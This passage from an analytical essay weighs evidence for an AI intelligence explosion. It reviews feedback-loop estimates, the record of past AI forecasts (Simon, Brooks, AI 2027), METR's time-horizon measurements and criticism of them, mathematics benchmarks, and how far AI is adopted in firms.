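Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answers are very likely too high. Engineering is also only part of research, so a fourfold gain in engineering needn't mean a fourfold gain in research. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that coding agents plausibly more than double the output of Anthropic's researchers. If the true gain was only a doubling, it works out to about 4 per cent per point.

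However, software efficiency may have been growing much faster than the threefold a year they assume. One estimate they cite is tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent if everything else stayed the same, and the present loop would pass. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents rose 100-fold in six months.

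The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. If the first ten points had made engineers only 1.5 times as productive, and the last six had accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, each of those six would have added almost 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. This split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been rising.

With so much uncertainty, the calculation is more useful for showing what people need to measure than for settling the question. In a note for METR (2026), two of its authors call it "very loose" and "a first draft", and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

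Passing the test wouldn't guarantee broad superintelligence either. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes the usual expectation that machines will surpass us in every field soon after they automate AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research. AI might therefore improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at work that is harder to check.

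Failing the test would not rule out every kind of explosion, because the test holds computing power fixed. A company whose models improve can earn more money and buy more chips, which makes the next models better. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone from one that also needs AI to design better chips, and from one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. A software loop too weak to cause an explosion on its own could still contribute to either of the other two kinds. Those would probably take longer, because building factories takes time. Local opposition can also block construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

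### Naam's larger gap

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it falls short by a factor of less than two. Their formula would produce a gap as wide as Naam's if those 16 ECI points made research only about 30 to 60 per cent more productive.

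Naam assumes that AI research has diminishing returns, so that each increase in capability produces a smaller speed-up, and that accelerating will take exponentially more money and computing power. He also cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, in which the company's models succeeded without help on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project consisted of ten such tasks in a row and any failure ruined it, the models would finish it without help only about 22 per cent of the time. Naam contrasts this with METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview can complete three-hour coding tasks 80 per cent of the time. He acknowledges that the tasks differ, but the gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as forecasts of how well models will do research.

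He expects AI to eventually improve itself without people, but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be the next to do so. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that several forecasters shortened their forecasts in November, after METR published measurements from inside Anthropic.

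*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel's reply that AI research resembles mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, he says, and by 2026 one had solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research also has plenty of easy gains for anyone persistent enough to pursue them. If he is right, today's weak self-improvement loop is a poor guide to next year's. But checking a new training method usually takes longer and costs more than checking a proof.

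The bottleneck rule gives another reason not to project the loop's present strength far into the future. If AI makes half the work instant, research goes at most twice as fast. The limit rises to five times as fast at 80 per cent, ten times at 90 per cent and 20 times at 95 per cent. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up research far more than automating the first few, so a loop can look weak for years and then strengthen quickly. It can also stay weak indefinitely if machines can't do those last tasks.

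## How past predictions about AI have turned out

Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. This would have sounded odd for most of the field's history, because its best-known early forecasts were far too optimistic.

| Forecaster | Claim | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years late |
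| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" | False in 1985 and still false |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine will more likely than not exist before 2000 | It didn't |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine will have "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | False in 1978 |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | The singularity would surprise him if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | It didn't come before 2005; open until 2030 |
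| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Machines will match human intelligence by 2029, and people will merge with them around 2045 | Both open |

Simon and Minsky helped found the field, so they didn't make their mistakes out of ignorance. They had watched early programs prove theorems and solve puzzles, and they expected the rest of intelligence to follow. Minsky's forecast appeared in *Life* magazine, and he later said the reporter had misquoted him. In the article he also predicts what amounts to a small intelligence explosion, in which the machine educates itself, reaches genius level in a few months and has incalculable powers a few months after that.

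In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a machine would pass a strict version of Turing's test by 2029, the first of Kurzweil's predicted dates. To pass, the machine must persuade judges in long text conversations that it is human. Vinge's predicted window will be harder to judge, because he gave no probability and Musk already thinks the singularity has happened.

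### Cars that drive themselves

In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's service began in Austin in 2025, with 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews twenty promises about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. He chose the promises himself, and executives looking for investors aren't a fair sample of expert opinion, but eighteen of the promises were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

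The count depends on what "self-driving" means. Waymo, Google's taxi company, carries passengers around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, but its software requests help from remote staff in uncertain situations. During a power cut in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests about dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions across the city.

Brooks predicted in 2018 that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo had one that "looks and feels like this" eight years early. Brooks doesn't count this as a plain miss, because remote staff help the cars. That standard is reasonable, but it has to apply to the executives' predictions too. If remote help disqualifies Waymo, Brooks was right and the executives are still wrong. If it doesn't, Brooks was eight years too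 pessimistic and many of the executives were several years too optimistic.

### Brooks's seven errors

Brooks (2017) proposes seven reasons why people get AI predictions wrong. The first and most general is Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

One mistake is to treat future technology as magic. Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who wouldn't know how it worked and so couldn't tell what its limits were. Newton might not guess that it needed recharging, and he might ask whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks says that when he doubts the dangers of superintelligence, people tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He is right that this reply is not an argument, but Good and Chalmers did not rely on it.

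Another mistake is to infer a program's general competence from its performance on one task. A person who can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether it is edible, but the image-labelling programs of 2017 could only label the photograph. Words such as "learn" and "understand", which Minsky called "suitcase words", each cover many different abilities. They encourage the same mistake because a program may have only one of those abilities.

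Brooks uses the iPod to illustrate "exponentialism", the assumption that exponential growth will continue. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone that year had 256, because customers stopped asking for more once a device could hold their whole music collection. Exponential growth can also end at a physical limit, or the growth may never have been exponential in the first place.

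Brooks calls the sixth error Hollywood scenarios, in which one invention appears and nothing else changes. In *Blade Runner*, for example, a detective calls an almost perfect artificial human from a coin-operated payphone. The last error is to expect new technology to spread as fast as a website update. He had seen factories still running software from 1990. The US Air Force plans to fly its B-52 bombers until at least 2040, though the last one was built in the early 1960s.

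The warning about deployment has held up best, and the car executives' experience supports it. It matters less for self-improvement, because an AI company can run a new model on its own computers without rewiring a factory.

The warning about competence has held up less well. Current models can answer the Frisbee questions. Brooks also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after one month of a first programming class, and that this was a long way from AI writing better AI. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026 agents had written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, either of which would take a person weeks or months. Brooks gave no date, so he hadn't made a forecast that could fail, but in less than nine years AI got at least as far as writing large programs.

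### Brooks's own forecasts

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. Few critics of AI hype have made predictions so open to being proved wrong. He predicted that some things would happen "by" a given year, others "no earlier than" a given year, and a few not in his lifetime. After eight years, he judged that his predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

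A "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right, though, because it comes true if the event happens after the given date or never happens. Brooks said that electric cars wouldn't reach 30 per cent of American sales before 2027. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts this as correct, even though the share in 2025 was under 8.5 per cent and he now thinks his date was probably wildly optimistic. Predicting "not before 2100" for every item would have scored at least as well. These forecasts deserve credit mainly where other people were promising something sooner, as they were with cars.

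Brooks's forecasts with both a start and an end date are more informative. He expected a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and said that somebody would already have published papers about it. He counts large language models as this advance, since they took off in 2023 and rest on a paper from 2017. The timing is impressive, but language models are deep neural networks, so they don't go beyond deep learning. Brooks had also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over.

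He was too optimistic about one AI product, a conversational agent with long-term memory, which he expected to be in use by 2025. He concedes that language models still need a way to remember particular events.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute invited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether those who were right about the near future had different views of the far future from those who were wrong.

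The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching a gold-medal score by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. An AI system reached that score in July 2025.

One surprising result is weak evidence, because a forecaster who gives 2.3 per cent to 43 different events should expect about one of them to happen, and Williams chose a striking case. But across all four of the tournament's questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had the best general record, expected the slowest. The Forecasting Research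 Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions also covered nuclear war, climate and pandemics, so the superforecasters' trouble seems to have been with AI in particular.

METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, judged by how long it takes a human expert, that the model can complete half the time. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Within two months of making her forecast, Cotra called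 it much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

No model had passed 24 hours when Cotra wrote this, but she reasoned that getting there from 12 hours would take only one more doubling, with ten months left. If the figure doubles every four months, it would reach about 68 hours in that time. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. Cotra doubts that her colleagues can write enough longer tasks to measure the models of late 2026, so her forecast may never be properly tested.

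Predictions that deep learning would stall are harder to score. The title of Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", gave no number or date, so both sides can cite it in their favor. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, so the title was badly wrong if it meant that progress was about to stop. The narrower idea that larger models alone wouldn't be enough has held up better, since scores on the first ARC puzzles stayed low until developers added new methods.

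He was more accurate when he made his predictions specific. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated claims, records his forecast that no single system would manage more than four of his ten test tasks by the end of 2025. By his own count, systems could still manage at most two in July 2026.

Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar reward, in 2025. The same collection marks this prediction as false. Williams reports that by September 2026 an AI system had produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve one of these problems. McLau missed by about nine months and named the wrong family of models, while Simon has missed by more than forty years, but both get the same mark when predictions are scored only as true or false.

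### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. It lists three mistakes. Kokotajlo expected America to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022, and the flood of AI propaganda he expected never came. Scott Alexander, who wrote that account, also co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he isn't an independent judge, but Williams, a sceptic, also thinks the story has held up surprisingly well.

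People remember the story because it came true, just as they remember Simon's forecast because it failed. If 100 people had each written a scenario in 2021, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of looking this good by luck, the chance that at least one would is over 99 per cent. The fair test of a forecaster known for one success is the next forecast, which nobody could have selected for its accuracy.

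In Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), AI agents take over programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. The writers said that 2027 was the single most likely year but that their medians were somewhat later. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median could fall in 2029 or 2030. If 2027 passes without these developments, the scenario will have been wrong, but that would not refute the writers' probability estimates.

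Reviewers have given the scenario very different marks:

- *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found it about one month ahead of events in September 2025, and noted that these were the easiest predictions to check.
- AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the group that wrote the scenario, put progress on its numerical measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate an event set in December 2027 would come in about May 2029.
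- The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. On how much AI was speeding up AI research, the group's own estimate was only 17 per cent of what it had predicted.
- Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with records from inside OpenAI and Google, and found that it overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by more than 100 times.

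The group replied to Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. It also conceded that its estimate of the research speed-up in early 2025 had been too high, explaining that METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Naam's comparison is harsh, since the scenario measured tasks on METR's scale and its writers had warned that real work might differ. But an intelligence explosion depends on real research, so a scenario that is nearly right about revenue but far off on research tasks may be wrong about what matters most.

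### The November revision

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. Its milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the group's forecasters now think this will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

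They had been revising their dates for a while. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is an AI that a company would value above all its human programmers. An August update changed little. In November, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

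The forecasts moved mainly because METR estimated in a report that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold, which puts events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. When the group graded the scenario's 2025 predictions, events had been far behind it on this kind of measure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

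Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. To make new forecasts, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up happened. In those, the median date for a superhuman researcher is February 2027. This method assumes that the model was sound and that an unlikely outcome occurred. If the model was wrong, the runs they kept may also be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues discuss possible faults in the model but reach no firm conclusion. The forecast doesn't rest on the filtering alone, because they also try simpler extrapolations, which give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

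*Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and criticises forecasters for not updating their estimates months earlier, when the companies were already describing the speed-up. A forecaster whose median moves by three years in one quarter didn't know the date to within three years beforehand, and may still not know it that precisely.

Some AI forecasts give dates, so they can be checked, but vague wording can still make them hard to prove wrong. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. If no such disaster happens by May 2027, that won't refute him, because "a reasonable chance" could mean 10 per cent. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", roughly a system cleverer than a Nobel laureate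 in most relevant fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for naming a date, tries to restate the prediction precisely enough for events to prove it wrong, and argues that they probably will.

### What AI researchers say when asked

The wording of a question can change expert forecasts more than evidence does. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, roughly one in seven of those it invited. It asked some of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption. Their combined answer gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined answer gave a 50 per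 cent chance by 2116.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The date predicted for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it is 69 years later. Perhaps people thought of nurses and plumbers when they read "occupation" and of work on a screen when they read "task". A headline writer could have reported either date as what experts believe.

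The answers also change quickly. Researchers' forecast for the same question about tasks moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT's release. The 2023 survey came before reasoning models and most coding agents, and its dates are now better evidence of how much expert opinion can shift than of when the predicted advances will happen.

### Whether the errors run one way

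Williams thinks the record on capabilities favours the people who expect superintelligence soon over many of their critics. He is probably right about 2022, when almost everyone underestimated progress. The record for the following years is more mixed. According to her blog, Planned Obsolescence, the forecasts Cotra registered in December 2024 for the end of 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters as a group also overestimated scores on a test of fixing real software bugs.

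That revenue result is awkward for the usual sceptical view that AI does well on tests but disappoints in the market. The forecast is also awkward for believers, because the forecaster takes rapid progress very seriously and still expected higher benchmark scores than AI achieved.

A forecaster can be wrong in different directions about similar kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its researcher had greatly underestimated AI performance on software jobs whose results are easy to check. The researcher had expected models to manage jobs of this kind about four times as long as the ordinary METR tasks they can handle, and now puts the ratio at around 20, possibly well over 100. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, models manage only a half to a third of the length they manage on METR's. A single forecast for all software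 work would have been too low for the easily checked jobs and too high for the tasks inside AI companies.

So readers can't correct these forecasts by a fixed amount, such as adding ten years to every date. Physical machines, most clearly self-driving cars and home robots, have usually arrived later than predicted. Since about 2020, abilities that a computer can check have often arrived earlier. AI research includes plenty of work that a computer can check, but it also requires judgements about which experiments are worth running, which nobody can check quickly. No intelligence explosion has happened, so none of these track records includes a correct forecast of one. The AI Futures Project has now named a year for its superhuman researcher, and readers will be able to check that forecast by January 2028.

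## How much AI has improved and how much of it reaches ordinary use

Defenders of the singularity often tell sceptics to look at what AI has done so far instead of at forecasts. They say its progress has been large and steady. But large progress isn't always steady, and the difference matters because an intelligence explosion requires progress that speeds up. Sceptics ask why most people's working lives look about the same if AI has improved so much.

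### How METR measures a time horizon

Defenders rely above all on METR's time horizons. METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, run each AI model on the same tasks, and record which ones it completes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they then fit a logistic curve to each model's results. In simplified form, using the same function σ as the ECI, the curve is

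chance of success = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* measures how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50 per cent, so *h* is called the 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person four hours.

The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 per cent chance. In the original paper it was roughly five times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, which makes *β* about 0.6. If that holds for a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, the curve gives these lengths:

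| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | About 3 hours |
| 95% | About half an hour |
| 99% | Under 5 minutes |

The ratio between the time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent success varies between models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of nearly 11.

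Since GPT-4, the 50 per cent horizon of the leading models has grown from minutes to days:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on a new set of tasks |

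*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures up to Opus 4.6. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* reports eight doublings between GPT-4 and the spring of 2026, when METR said it could no longer measure the best models accurately.

METR was running out of hard tasks. It had enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January (METR, 2026), but only 31 of those take a person eight hours or more. A model with a true success rate of 50% on such long tasks could easily complete anywhere from 10 to 21 of the 31 by chance. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

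### Objections to the measure

*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method makes the smooth trend almost inevitable. Because METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more long task will nearly always appear to continue the trend. METR also tends to add only models it expects to be among the best.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested part of this by re-analysing METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Fithian found that difficulty mostly does rise evenly, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

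That makes recent progress look more impressive. The time horizon took 21 months to grow from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40, and most of that growth was in the easy stretch. It then took only 14 months to reach Opus 4.6's 12 hours, although those doublings were harder. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's range, the doubling time fell from about 6.3 months to 4.8.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people. Problems with the sample affect the horizons' lengths more than their growth rate. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical programmers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

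The unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem. A computer scores them all, none involves working with other people, and mistakes rarely have consequences. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) accepts that most jobs that take people months require collaboration. It says its tasks can't settle whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project, either with a manager's usual feedback or with none. The trend would still be informative if the gap between tests and real work stayed constant. Naam argues that it is growing, since the 80 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own work rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

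In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus also objects that the graph covers only software, so it doesn't show that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. He adds that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar, since nobody would employ a programmer who failed at half the jobs.

Marcus is right that 50 per cent reliability is a low bar, but raising it mostly delays progress rather than eliminating it. METR found that the length of tasks models can complete with 80 per cent reliability was growing at a similar rate to the length they can complete with 50 per cent. If these lengths double every 3.6 months and the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape, a model will reach any given task length at 80 per cent reliability about eight months after an earlier one reached it at 50 per cent. The delay is about 18 months for 95 per cent and 28 months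 for 99 per cent. Marcus would answer that METR has no data at 95 or 99 per cent, and nobody knows whether the curve keeps its shape at those levels.

### METR's November update

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended.

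Horizons have kept growing. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that they now double about every 3.6 months and that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling at that rate means tenfold growth a year. Williams reads METR's result as a doubling every three to four months, which means eightfold to sixteenfold growth a year. At Williams's rates, horizons would take 17 to 23 months to grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year.

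The one-week figure is also uncertain, because METR estimated how long people would need for the added tasks. If those estimates are twice as long as they should be, the horizon is about one doubling too high, which puts the models nearly four months behind where they seem to be. Taken at face value, the result already exceeds Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year.

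Kinniment and colleagues also tested judgement, and the models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a collection of conceptual arguments that already had ratings, which seems to be a similar test.

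The accounts of the evaluation-design test are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America says newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, but Faisal says no model cleared it. Perhaps the bar was competent work, and an evaluation can be competent without being useful to METR. If so, judgement is also improving, although a few verbal grades are not enough to measure how fast.

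The models are probably weak here because developers can't easily train them on work that no computer can check, such as choosing a research direction. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic, welcomed the more creative tests and said the poor results didn't surprise him.

### The capabilities index and mathematics

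The ECI combines many benchmarks, so it is a broader measure than METR's software tasks. According to Epoch AI, the top score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the top score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and it has gained about 14 or 15 points a year since then.

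AI has improved most dramatically in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of hard problems with answers that a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6 per cent.

The two scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The correction explains very little of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 per cent on the whole set would be only about 9 per cent on the rest. The test is now little use for measuring further progress, because there are hardly any points left to gain.

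AI has also contributed to proofs that mathematicians had sought for generations. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to produce a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, says Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Williams, citing the Lean community's blog, reports that the proof has passed independent verification.

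A Lean check shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. People still have to confirm that the statement in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, with no hidden assumptions. That is much easier than reading the proof because the statement and its definitions are far shorter.

The status of the Navier–Stokes result is less certain. The equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem is to determine whether their solutions always stay smooth or can break down. In September, OpenAI claimed that a model it had not released had produced a solution. Williams says only that a computer-checked proof "appears" to have solved the problem, and his qualification is sensible until specialists outside the company agree.

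Both results are strong evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They are weaker evidence about AI's judgement, because people chose these problems long ago and a computer could check the answers. Alpoge's part in the work makes it hard to say how much Claude could have done alone.

### Whether "steady" is the right word

The defenders are right that progress has been steady, in the sense that it hasn't stalled for long. But growth has probably sped up, so they understate their case if they mean that its rate has been constant. METR's original paper found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold growth a year, compared with tenfold now. The ECI also rose faster after the spring of 2024.

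But the speed-up in 2024 is poor evidence for an intelligence explosion. By then, people had found better methods, such as training models to reason at length, and studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made even engineers faster.

The case that progress sped up again in 2026 is clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise the old rate. METR estimates that progress in the unreleased models has nearly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the benchmarks behind the estimate favour tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster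 by comparison.

Progress can also follow a smooth curve while its causes change. In November OpenAI published the perplexity of its models, which measures how badly they predict text. A perplexity of eight means that a model typically gives the correct next piece of a word a probability of one in eight, so lower is better. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that clear gains began again with GPT-5.3.

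On this evidence, most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from further training and longer reasoning, while the models' ability to predict text hardly changed. Marcus credits much of the more recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters. The measurements of text prediction may be imperfect, since models divide text into pieces differently, and Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. If the evidence is right, though, the trend continued because developers found new methods when progress from old ones slowed. They have done this several times, but nothing guarantees that they will do it again.

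### How much has reached firms and users

Ordinary use has grown more slowly than test scores. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. At METR's current doubling time, the tasks AI can complete would become almost five times as long over eight months.

The comparison is a bit unfair, because a share of firms can't grow tenfold from 22 per cent. The question also counts a café owner who asks a chatbot to write her menu the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents. Still, a gain of four points in eight months is slow. At that pace, reaching half of firms would take more than four and a half years, although new technologies often spread faster once they are common.

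Price is probably not the main obstacle to ordinary use. One Useful Thing reports that the cost of a correct answer on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a drop of about 750 times. It also counts 180 models that are better than GPT-4 was at its release, 19 of which can run on a phone.

Programming is a good place to look for larger effects, because the models are best at it and programmers were early users. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

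A bottleneck could explain why coding activity rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Suppose that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, in line with the rise in activity, and leaves everything else unchanged, including testing, design and deciding what to build. Releases would then rise by 30 per cent if coding had been about 36 per cent of the work, and even instant coding would raise them by only about 56 per cent. Alternatively, programmers may be writing more code than they need because it is now easy to produce. Downloads stayed flat, which suggests that people did not especially want many of the extra releases.

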